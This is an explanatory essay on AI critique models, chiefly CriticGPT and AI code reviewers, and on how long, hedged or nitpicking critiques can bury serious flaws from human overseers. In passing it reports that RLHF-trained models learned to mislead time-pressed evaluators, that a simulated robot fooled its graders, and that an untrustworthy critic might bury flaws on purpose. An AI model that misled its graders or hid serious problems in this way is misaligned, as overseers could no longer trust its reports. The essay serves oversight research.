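# Verbosity and hedging in AI critiques, and what they do to oversight

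## How AI critiques support oversight, and how they might fail a reader

An AI critique is an AI model's written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, usually one produced by another AI model. Programmers read critiques before accepting new code, and contractors read them while grading the answers that chatbots learn from. The model that writes the critique is the critic, each criticism in it is a remark, and the person or model that reads it and decides what to do about the work is the overseer. The idea of using AI critiques grew out of a difficulty with training from human feedback, a standard method for getting language models to do what people want.

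### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning a system tries out behaviour, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Somebody has to supply the rule that computes the number, and for most things people want, such as a clean table or a helpful answer, nobody knows how to write that rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people's choices stand in for it. A contractor watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the picks. It scores every moment of a clip. If R1 and R2 are the total scores of the two clips, it puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

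exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)),

so equal totals mean a coin toss and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training moves the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded picks, and the robot meanwhile learns to act in ways that score well. The method needs people who can recognise good behaviour, even if they could never demonstrate it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. A team of 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the resulting answers to those of a model more than a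 hundred times larger that had not been trained this way. The paper lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the remaining faults.

### Where human judgement runs out

A reward model that learns from people also learns their mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluators. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

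The problem is harder to fix for text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (7 billion parameters) with this kind of reward and then asked people to judge the output. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program. After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their output, although it was hardly more often correct. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% under one of the two reward models. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. For the programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which resembles how their evaluators checked code. Experts without a time limit would presumably have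 caught more errors, but they cost too much to use for training at scale.

Reviewers can struggle with the amount of AI-written code as well as its difficulty. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a 2025 talk about code review at OpenAI, Trębacz said that the rate at which AI systems produce code is growing exponentially and human attention is not keeping up. People may then stop understanding what their own software does.

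Researchers call work on these problems scalable oversight. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills", which concerns work beyond the overseer's ability rather than scarce attention. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer to call this second problem "amplified oversight" to distinguish it from the first. Critiques could in principle help with both.

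AI critiques can help oversight only if checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) name this as a key assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and it is plausible for a bug on a particular line of code. The record so far is mixed. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That is true only if "protocol" is read narrowly, because Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 OpenAI's critic was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports, in reviewing earlier research, that critiques help people evaluate summaries and code, but that critics also report problems that do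 not exist.

### What a critic takes in and puts out

A critic receives a task and an attempt at it, and returns text. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". In its example, a model calculates that a razor costs 75 cents, and the critique points out that the second pack was free, which lowers the price to 25 cents. Some critics also attach each remark to a quote from the work. CriticGPT, the OpenAI model that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained to review code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, does this.

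Here is an invented case. Somebody asks a model for a Python function that deletes backup files older than a given number of days, and gets this:

```python
import os, time

def delete_old_backups(folder, days):
    cutoff = time.time() - days * 86400
    for name in os.listdir(folder):
        path = os.path.join(folder, name)
        if os.path.getmtime(path) > cutoff:
            os.remove(path)
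```

A critic reads the request and the code and writes:

- Replace the number 86400 with a named constant such as SECONDS_PER_DAY.
- Make sure to test the function thoroughly before using it.
- os.listdir already returns full paths, so the call to os.path.join is an error.
- The comparison points the wrong way: the function deletes files newer than the cutoff and keeps the older ones.
- The function may possibly fail if the folder contains subfolders.

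The remark about the comparison identifies a serious flaw, one that should change the overseer's decision. Anyone who runs this function with a setting of 30 days loses every backup from the past month. The remark about 86400 is a nitpick, true of this program but too minor to be worth the reader's time. The advice to test is generic because it would fit almost any program. The claim about os.listdir is a false alarm, because that command returns bare file names and the code handles them correctly. It probably takes the reader more time than the nitpick and the generic remark combined, since the reader has to look up what the command does before dismissing the claim.

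The critic hedges its remark about subfolders, using wording that signals doubt. This is reasonable, because os.remove fails on a subfolder but the critic cannot see whether the folder has any. If the critic had hedged its remark about the comparison in the same words, a hurried reader would have had less reason to check it. How far a reader can rely on such wording depends on the critic's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

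### The first large experiment

Saunders and colleagues ran the first large test of whether critiques help people, at OpenAI in 2022. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, for instance the setting of a story. The researchers had contractors write remarks on summaries and trained a model in the style of GPT-3 to imitate them. They also trained it to predict whether a contractor would call a given remark helpful. (They use "critique" for each single criticism, which is a remark in the terms used here.)

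In the experiment, labellers received a summary of a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and had to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight distinct remarks from the model, sorted by the model's own helpfulness score. Labellers could copy a remark into their list with one click, and they edited only 15% of the remarks they copied. The summaries came from the model, from people working honestly, or from people who had deliberately inserted a hard-to-detect flaw.

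Labellers who saw AI critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were major or critical. Labellers who saw critiques also rated the work lower. Without critiques, they found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

The labellers behind those figures probably used some judgment rather than accepting whatever a critic showed them. Each deliberately misleading summary contained a seeded flaw, one that researchers planted to see who would find it. Labellers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged what the labellers wrote, and accepted nearly the same share from both groups, 71% with help and 73% without. If labellers had copied the critic indiscriminately,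 that gap would probably have been wider.

An earlier trial varied the number of remarks shown to labellers. They wrote down 0.74 flaws per summary with no remarks, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They took about 6.3 minutes both with no remarks and with eight. Taken at face value, these results are evidence against the idea that additional remarks hinder readers.

But the labellers' job was to find flaws, so every true remark helped at least a little. An overseer usually has to make a decision. The researchers had begun with a task closer to that, in which people chose the better of two answers and the majority view of five unaided people served as the standard. Critiques written by humans measurably improved accuracy, but those written by the model made only small improvements that were within the noise. The team dropped the task because detecting an effect took too much labelling.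 The display also made the remarks easier to use by showing at most eight, with the highest-scoring first.

Saunders and colleagues concede that some of the flaws labellers found with help were unimportant or "nit-picky". In one of their published samples, a summary about an American politician's view of human rights had "principals" where it needed "principles". The critic made five remarks on the summary, all about that one word, and two of them proposed a wrong correction.

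### Missed flaws and buried flaws

A critique can fail an overseer by missing a serious flaw, or by burying it among other remarks so that the overseer doesn't act on it. The result is the same for the owner of the backups. The remedies conflict, because missed flaws call for a critic that searches harder and reports more of what it suspects, while buried flaws call for a shorter critique, or at least one with the serious remark at the top.

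The chance that the overseer acts on a serious flaw is the product of two others:

(chance that the critique mentions it) × (chance that the overseer acts on it once mentioned).

A longer critique can mention more flaws and still protect people less, if overseers act on a smaller share of what it mentions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a short critique mentions 50% of all serious flaws and overseers act on 90% of those, so they act on 45% of all serious flaws. If a longer critique mentions 70%, but overseers act on only 60% of those because they have more text to read, they act on 42% of all serious flaws.

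Real data seldom show clearly whether the critique missed a flaw or the reader overlooked it. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, labellers with help still failed to write down the seeded flaw in 55% of cases. That figure combines cases in which no remark mentioned the flaw with cases in which a remark did but the labeller passed it over. The released data record both the remarks shown and the remarks used, so someone could count the two kinds of case separately.

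People sometimes read a correct remark, think about it and reject it, so a neglected remark was not necessarily buried. In the talk, Trębacz recalled taking several of the OpenAI critic's comments for mistakes and finding out only after an hour of investigation that the critic was right. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured something similar with people who checked facts in AI-written sentences. When the AI assistant had reached the right verdict, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict answered correctly 86% of the time, against 71% for raters without help. The assisted raters were wrong the other 14% of the time despite seeing the correct verdict. Clutter or distrust may have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate them. To count the flaws missed because of burying, one would have to show the serious remark alone to one group of overseers and inside the full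 critique to another, then measure the difference between the groups.

### The argument in five premises

The argument against wordy, hedged and trivial critiques is easier to test one claim at a time. Such critiques could fail a reader because of an accident of training or because an untrustworthy critic intends them to.

1. The overseer has limited attention and leans on the critique when deciding. If overseers inspected the work fully every time and reached the same decisions with the critique as without it, this premise would be false, and a bad critique would waste some reading time and do no other harm. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) treats the opposite as a live danger in the refereeing of scientific papers, where an AI critique may anchor the human's judgement.

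2. Critics produce many remarks that should not affect the decision. A count could refute this: take the critiques that current critics write at their ordinary settings, and see whether most of the remarks report serious flaws. The count has to be recent, because a critic from 2022 is poor evidence about one from 2026.

3. Such remarks lower the chance that the overseer acts on the serious one. Equal rates of action in the two groups described above would refute it. The experimenter would have to ask what the overseer did about the particular flaw, since a pile of nitpicks might get bad work rejected for the wrong reasons. The argument depends on this premise more than on any other. Without it, the remarks in the second premise are a nuisance and little else.

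4. Ordinary training does not remove these remarks and may add to them. The suspicion comes from Wen and colleagues' result: people who grade critiques under time pressure may reward what looks thorough, as people who grade answers do. It would be wrong if critics came out of standard training from human feedback with a smaller share of such remarks than they had before, while still reporting as many serious flaws. The condition is necessary because a critic can also improve its share by keeping quiet.

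5. The usual measures do not reveal the loss. Researchers commonly score a critic by how many known flaws its critiques mention, or by how helpful readers find them. A buried flaw counts as a success on the first of these scores and need not hurt the second. To refute the premise, one could rank several critics by their usual scores and again by how often their overseers decide correctly. If the two rankings agreed, the usual scores would be good enough.

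## Length: more remarks catch more flaws and raise more false alarms

A critique can be long because it contains many remarks or because each remark is wordy. An editor can shorten a wordy remark without losing anything, but removing a whole remark may remove the one that mattered. Most of the evidence concerns the number of remarks.

The little evidence on wordiness comes from code review. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a trial in which expert developers read AI reviews of ten Java methods. The developers criticised some reviews as too verbose, even though the prompt asked for fewer than 50 words per review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers write more readable comments than AI reviewers do. Neither result shows whether extra words make anyone overlook a flaw.

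In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, and looked closely at the number of remarks it made. Newer models have long overtaken it, but it still matters here because the researchers made that number a setting they could adjust.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Contractors who compare critiques may be unable to tell whether an obscure claim about the code is true, and they may not notice a bug that every critique missed. McAleese and colleagues reduced both problems by having contractors plant the bugs. The contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had just caught it in a review. They could also run a critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to check that the critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.

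The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each critique they answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it mention the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one "fake problem", meaning a false alarm?
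- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

The instructions told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train the critic. When they left the altered code out of the training data, the critics did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors disagreed too often about critiques of code with no known bug.

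The questions about nitpicks and fake problems measure only whether a critique contains at least one. A critique with eight remarks is therefore more likely to do badly than a critique with two, even if the individual remarks are equally good.

### What CriticGPT caught

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Among possible reasons, the researchers ranked the shortness of the human reviews first, ahead of gaps in knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Contractors made fewer remarks when they worked without CriticGPT than when they worked with it.

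Critiques from CriticGPT contained nitpicks and false alarms much more often than human critiques, but less often than critiques from ChatGPT. Contractors working with CriticGPT produced more of them than contractors working alone, but fewer than CriticGPT alone. False alarms sometimes led contractors to make labelling mistakes, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

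In one published sample, CriticGPT made a good remark alongside two weak ones. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir. CriticGPT pointed out a real security hole: the function checked only how the path began, so a folder with a similar name would pass. But it also objected that the function opened files only for reading and that it printed error messages, and it concluded that all "these issues must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other two issues. A reader who trusted its tone would think all three were urgent.

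The researchers also tested the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

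That comparison probably makes the critic look better than it was. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, both rates would mean the same number of downgraded answers overall. Even so, the critic would have been useful for choosing which answers to recheck.

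### A search that sets the number of remarks

After training, the researchers added a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It makes the critic write more remarks than it otherwise would, then picks the best of the resulting critiques. CriticGPT's remarks open with quotations, which the researchers call highlights, and the procedure relies on them.

1. The program starts the critique with the characters that open a quotation, so the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four different continuations.
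2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the marker that ends each of these two critiques, along with the last paragraph if that paragraph has no highlight. It then opens another quotation, which forces the critic to add a remark even though it had finished. It samples four continuations of each critique, eight in all, and again keeps the best two.
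4. It repeats the third step until it has completed four rounds.
5. It chooses the final critique from all the candidates of all the rounds.

The first round produces 4 candidates and each of the other three produces 8, which makes 28. In general, with n continuations, k survivors and d rounds, the number is n × [k × (d − 1) + 1]. The winner is the candidate with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × number of highlights,

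where rm_score is the reward model's score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1 per highlight, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins. The two tie at 0.2, where the three extra highlights exactly offset the 0.6-point difference in reward. A long critique made of poor remarks would have a lower reward score and need a larger modifier to win.

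McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques with two, three, four and five highlights on average. Critiques with more highlights more often covered all the severe problems, but they also more often contained spurious ones. The modifier can therefore trade precision for recall without any retraining. The standard version of CriticGPT averages four highlights. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but with four to seven highlights on average they never became very precise.

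Without the search, CriticGPT's critiques were much more precise than ChatGPT's, but they could be less comprehensive on ChatGPT's own bugs. The researchers thought this was partly because the critic had become more conservative and partly because it had less training compute than ChatGPT. They also noticed that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The ratings probably encouraged this, because a remark about a kind of error that contractors seldom planted would rarely earn credit for catching the known bug and could lower the critique's rating as a nitpick or a false alarm.

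CriticGPT without search had both higher precision and higher recall on ChatGPT's own bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so it had learned more than caution. Training improved the whole trade-off between precision and recall, and the search then let the researchers choose a point along it.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each remark independently has a 15% chance of identifying the serious flaw, a 20% chance of being a false alarm, and a 65% chance of reporting something true but minor. A critique of n remarks then catches the flaw with probability 1 − 0.85ⁿ and contains at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.80ⁿ. It catches the flaw without raising any false alarms with probability 0.80ⁿ − 0.65ⁿ.

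| Remarks | Catches the serious flaw | At least one false alarm | Catches the flaw, no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 36% | 22% |
| 5 | 56% | 67% | 21% |
| 10 | 80% | 89% | 9% |

In this example, precision is constant, with one remark in five a false alarm at every length, but a ten-remark critique almost certainly contains at least one. The chance that a critique catches the flaw without raising a false alarm is highest at three remarks, where it is 24%. A reader who stops trusting a critique after its first mistake would therefore do better with a short one.

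Each further remark also helps less. The first has a 15% chance of revealing the flaw. The tenth has a 3.5% chance of being the first to reveal it, because one of the earlier nine usually has already. But the tenth is just as likely as the first to be a false alarm.

All this assumes that remarks fail independently, but real remarks don't. A critic that has misunderstood the program may write ten remarks based on the same misunderstanding, and a critic asked to put its strongest points first has weaker ones left for the end. Later remarks are therefore probably worse than in the example.

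*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the decline in how many new errors each further remark catches. Language models inserted errors into machine learning papers that a conference had accepted, each error undermining one of the paper's main claims, which gave 713 test cases. Critics then had to name up to ten suspect passages, the most significant first. GPT-5's first passage contained the error in 9.0% of cases, its first three in 19.2%, its first six in 30.0% and its first ten in 39.1%. If each passage had had the same independent 9.0% chance of containing the error, ten would have found 61% of the errors. The shortfall is partly because GPT-5 often named fewer than ten passages, and partly because it could not find some errors however many passages it named.

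Which critic did best in that experiment also depended on how much the reader was willing to check. Grok 4's first passage was right 8.8% of the time, compared with 5.9% for DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1. With ten passages allowed, DeepSeek led by 35.2% to 23.4%. Xi and colleagues use the number of passages as a stand-in for the reader's effort, but they did not count false alarms, so their figures measure only the benefit of length.

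### Running the critic again

Another way to get more remarks is to run a critic several times and pool what it reports. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave a GPT-5.6 model 110 flawed programs and 150 correct ones. The flawed programs had passed the tests shown to the model but failed hidden ones. In a single reading, the model raised a blocking objection to 10.7% of the flawed programs. Over eight readings, it raised at least one such objection to 30.0% of the flawed programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. The eighth reading still added about two percentage points to the share of flawed programs flagged.

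Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised recall to 48.2% and objections to correct programs to 36.0%. Compared with the eight readings, recall was 18 points higher and false alarms were 20 points higher, a worse ratio than for the first eight readings. Dong also added a sentence to the critic's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. Recall rose by 31 points and objections to correct programs by 21, so a change of wording can affect a critic's results as much as many extra readings.

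Pooling repeated reviews may raise the share of false remarks, because true ones tend to recur. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same code for security holes five times. Of the findings that matched a hole listed by Snyk's own analysis tool, 85% appeared in all five scans. Only 14% of the other reports did, and half appeared in a single scan. Pooling the scans would therefore add few listed holes and many one-off reports, though some of those may be real holes that Snyk's tool had missed.

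This seems to conflict with Dong's result, in which repetition nearly tripled recall. The likely reason is that Dong's flaws were harder to find, since they had already survived a set of tests. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) found a similar benefit for hard cases. Ten identical scans with GPT-5 mini each reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they reported 243 different locations, only 56 of which appeared in every scan. For one group of five vulnerabilities, a typical scan reported one and the ten scans together reported four. But each additional scan added fewer new findings, with an average of 32 from the second and 18 from the third.

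Critics miss some flaws however many remarks they make. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many more of them came with the 22 extra catches. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that AI reviewers together made many more comments than human reviewers, yet humans raised about nine concerns per paper that no AI reviewer did, on matters such as scope and novelty. Asking a critic for more remarks is unlikely to reveal a kind of problem it doesn't look for.

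Filtering can help critics catch more flaws without raising the proportion of false alarms. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested critics on 1,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that others review before accepting. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten reviews of each pull request and then merge them, keeping valid points and discarding wrong ones. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, with little further gain after five reviews. The reported scores imply that precision stayed at about 17%.

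Even when precision holds steady, a critic that finds twice as many real problems also makes about twice as many bad remarks. The reader of the merged reviews had more than twice as many bad remarks to get through as before.

### More remarks from a worse critic

When one critic writes more, its recall rises. But length and recall are only loosely linked across different critics, as Zeng and colleagues found when they compared four review tools. All four used DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers checked the tools' remarks against changes that human reviewers had asked for.

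| Tool | Remarks per pull request | Recall | Unmatched remarks per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review | 1.7 | 25.5% | 1.4 |
| LLM-Review | 2.4 | 25.6% | 2.2 |
| CR-Agent | 3.4 | 19.5% | 3.2 |
| Hybrid-Review | 8.0 | 28.4% | 7.6 |

Hybrid-Review, which feeds the model warnings from conventional code-checking software, made almost five times as many remarks as PR-Review, and its recall was three percentage points higher. Most of the remarks the warnings added were useless. CR-Agent, in which two AI agents debate the code, wrote twice as much as PR-Review and caught fewer flaws.

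An unmatched remark is not always a false alarm, since the human reviewers may have missed a problem or chosen not to mention a minor one. To see what was going wrong, Zeng and colleagues read 100 unmatched remarks about how programs behave. Nearly half did not take the surrounding code into account. One was a warning that a line might crash if a variable had the wrong type, although the same set of changes had given it the right type.

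A critic can also make more bad remarks while writing fewer remarks overall. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 real bugs to compare a single review with a review followed by an instruction to look for missed bugs. With GPT-5.2, the second look raised recall from 27.0% to 32.8%. The ratio of useful remarks to noise, meaning remarks that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant, fell from 5.1 to 2.0. The published percentages imply that total remarks per pull request fell from about 7.6 to 6.4, while noisy remarks rose from about 1.2 to 2.2.

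So the pressure to find something caused the harm there, and limiting the number of remarks would not have prevented it. The harm was greater with the smaller GPT-5 mini. Its recall rose from 18.4% to 27.6%, but by the same calculation its noisy remarks more than tripled, to about 4.5 per pull request. Pereira and colleagues suggest that small models told to look for more issues have trouble reporting that there are none.

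Code review agents from 2026 still differ widely in how they balance recall and precision. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested several against 1,505 known review comments. Anthropic's Claude Code had a recall of 23–29% and a precision of 7–8% when it ran on Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max. With the newer Claude 4.8 Opus, its precision doubled to 16% and its recall dropped to 13%. OpenAI's Codex had a precision of 28% but a recall of only 5%.

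The trade-off may be weakening for the strongest models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 177 errors into recent astrophysics papers and gave reviewers either a one-sentence request for a referee report or very long instructions. The long instructions roughly halved the number of general issues flagged, but GPT-5.5 still detected about as many of the inserted errors (61.3% against 60.5%). Most systems tested had false-alarm rates below 10%, although the researchers counted only clear-cut claims. If each remark in the worked example had a 10% chance of being a false alarm, ten remarks would include at least one false alarm 65% of the time, compared with 89% at the original rate.

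### When another remark is worth it

Adding remarks to a critique can raise recall but never lower it, so a longer critique may suit a reader who fears missing a serious flaw. But the false alarms that come with it are hard to skip, because a reader usually can't recognise one without checking it. The case for length is stronger when missing a flaw would do serious harm.

If, in the worked example, reading a remark takes one minute and refuting a false alarm takes ten more, each remark takes three minutes on average. First remarks then take 20 minutes of the reader's time for each serious flaw they reveal, and tenth remarks take 86. Eighty-six minutes is little time to spend finding a serious flaw in a program that might delete a month of backups, but far too much for a summary of a newspaper article.

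The right length also depends on how many problems the work has. PR-Review, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 38% of the requested changes in pull requests with one requested change, but only 9% in those with five or more. It averaged 1.3 remarks per pull request, too few to cover five problems.

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) found that AI reviews of 20 submissions rarely missed a concern that would get the paper rejected. The reviews also included between 4 and 54 comments per paper that matched nothing the human reviewers had said, and reviews that recovered more of the human comments tended to have a higher rate of unmatched ones. An author with weeks to revise may accept that, but a contractor grading chatbot answers all day probably would not.

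McAleese and colleagues said they did not know the best balance for training. To find it, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each point on the curve, train a model on each set and compare the models, which was too expensive. Companies that sell code review have had to choose a balance anyway. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports an average of about 5.1 comments per review and no comments in 29% of reviews, while OpenAI's later code reviewer gives up some recall for precision.

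These choices depend on what readers do with the remarks. In the worked example, if overseers act on 90% of the serious remarks in a five-remark critique, a ten-remark critique protects them better as long as they act on more than about 62% of its serious remarks. If later remarks are weaker than the example assumes, a smaller drop from 90% would be enough to make the shorter critique better.

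## True remarks that do not matter

The worked example assumed that 65% of a critic's remarks are true but minor, and counted only the serious flaws and the false alarms. Somebody still has to read the minor remarks. A reader can settle a false alarm by showing that the critic was wrong, but can only object that a true but trivial remark wasn't worth mentioning.

### Nitpicks, generic remarks and inflated remarks

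*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a nitpick from Meta, where two specially trained Llama models reviewed code for more than 5,000 engineers. Several functions in a C++ program used the same three lines to fetch some data. The critic suggested moving the lines into a shared helper function, to "improve maintainability and reduce redundancy". Wong and colleagues found the suggestion puzzling because the code was so simple. Following it would save a few lines, but the next person to read the code would have one more function to look up.

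The critic's instructions probably contributed to this. Meta's prompt listed a dozen kinds of problem to look for, including repeated code, missing documentation and plain numbers that should be named constants. Developers who tried the system complained most about remarks on these three. (The remark about 86400 in the backup example is of the third kind.) A critic given a list like this can find at least one of the listed problems in almost any program.

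A remark is generic if it would still make sense in a critique of a different program. "Make sure to test the function thoroughly" is generic by this standard, but the remark about the three repeated lines is not. Generic advice may be good, but the reader learns nothing about the work from it, because the critic could have written it without reading the code.

In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) judged ChatGPT's comments on code. They first labelled each comment as meaningful or not meaningful, but gave this up after 30 comments because some comments were not wrong but gave the developer nothing to do. Most of these proposed further changes without identifying any problem in the code. Others amounted to "are you sure this is really what you want to do?", and a few only summarised the change.

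An inflated remark presents a minor point as a grave one. The nitpick about 86400 would be inflated if the critic called the number a critical risk and said that nobody should use the program until it was replaced. The critic would still be describing the code correctly, but would be wrong about how much the problem matters. A reader can skip an honest nitpick in seconds, but has to investigate an inflated one before finding out that little is at stake. The reader may also learn to discount the word "critical" the next time it appears. CriticGPT's review of the /safedir function contained two inflated remarks.

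### Hard cases

The subject of a remark is a poor guide to whether it matters. Crupi and colleagues found that a complaint about a name, the typical nitpick, exposed a real bug in a change to Certbot, a program that renews websites' security certificates. The change shortened two lists of domains if they grew too long, one for successful renewals and one for failed ones. In the code for the failures, the programmer had typed the wrong variable name, so an overlong list of failures would have replaced the list of successes. ChatGPT noticed the mistake, but the human reviewers did not. In a long critique, a reader could easily dismiss a remark about a wrong variable name as a quibble.

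A name can also cause trouble when the code does what its author intended. Suppose the second setting of the backup function were called "keep" instead of "days", and the author meant the number of days to keep backups. A colleague takes it for the number of copies and enters 5, expecting to keep the last five monthly backups. Once someone has corrected the comparison, the function deletes everything older than five days. A critic might write "the name keep is unclear, consider something more descriptive", which most programmers would treat as a nitpick. The remark "keep means days here, but the monthly job passes a number of copies" would give them a reason to stop. A critic who leaves out the consequence can make a serious flaw look trivial, even in a critique that contains nothing else.

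Error handling is harder. These two lines replace a file with a newer version from the internet:

```python
with open(path, "w") as f:
    f.write(download(url))
```

A program that opens a file for writing before it downloads the new contents has a serious flaw. Opening the file empties it, so if the connection fails, the old contents are lost and nothing replaces them. A critic who says "Add error handling" is on the right subject, but a programmer who followed that advice might well catch the error, log it and carry on with an empty file. The fix is to finish the download before opening the file. The critic's advice would suit most programs, so it is generic even here, and it would be generous to say that the critic had found the flaw.

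A critic's score depends heavily on how generously its comments are graded. Crupi and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT raised the same points as human reviewers. They recorded a partial match when a human told the developer to throw an exception and ChatGPT suggested improving the error handling. Partial matches also included cases where ChatGPT found the same problem but proposed a different fix. ChatGPT fully matched 10% of the 447 human comments. Counting partial matches raised the figure to 23%.

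### How common they are in code review

Most of ChatGPT's comments in that study matched nothing the human reviewers had said. Crupi and colleagues examined a random sample of these unmatched comments and felt able to judge 269 of them. They called 43% meaningful, 25% not meaningful and 32% generic. Even the meaningful ones were not necessarily important. One recommended adding detail to a log message to make debugging easier, which many programmers would call a nitpick. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old when the study appeared.

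The researchers then gave ChatGPT more of the surrounding code. It approved 56% of the changes without raising any issue, up from 4%, although human reviewers had found something to improve in every one. Generic comments fell to 21% of the unmatched comments that the researchers could judge, but meaningful comments also fell, from 43% to 31%, and nearly half were now not meaningful.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger count, covering 4,486 comments by four AI review tools on GitHub and 1,166 comments that people wrote in the same projects over the same periods. The tools ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. A language model sorted the comments into those with no suggestion (praise, or a summary of the code), only general suggestions, such as "Suggest to test thoroughly", or at least one specific suggestion. Another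 model compared the code before and after to see whether the developer had acted on any specific suggestion. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models were correct about 91% of the time in picking out the ones that developers had acted on.

| Source of comments | No suggestion | General only | Specific | Acted on, of all comments | Acted on, of specific comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
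| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 15.7% | 24.8% | 59.6% | 4.2% | 7% |
| code-review-gpt | 1.6% | 18.1% | 80.3% | 0.9% | 1% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | 15.4% | 7.4% | 77.1% | 19.2% | 25% |
| ai-codereviewer | 3.6% | 2.4% | 94.1% | 6.5% | 7% |
| Human reviewers | 15.9% | 3.7% | 80.5% | 60.0% | 75% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. The general comments column probably understates how much generic advice developers had to read. ChatGPT-CodeReview, for instance, posts a single comment about a whole file, and the entire comment counts as specific if it contains one specific suggestion.

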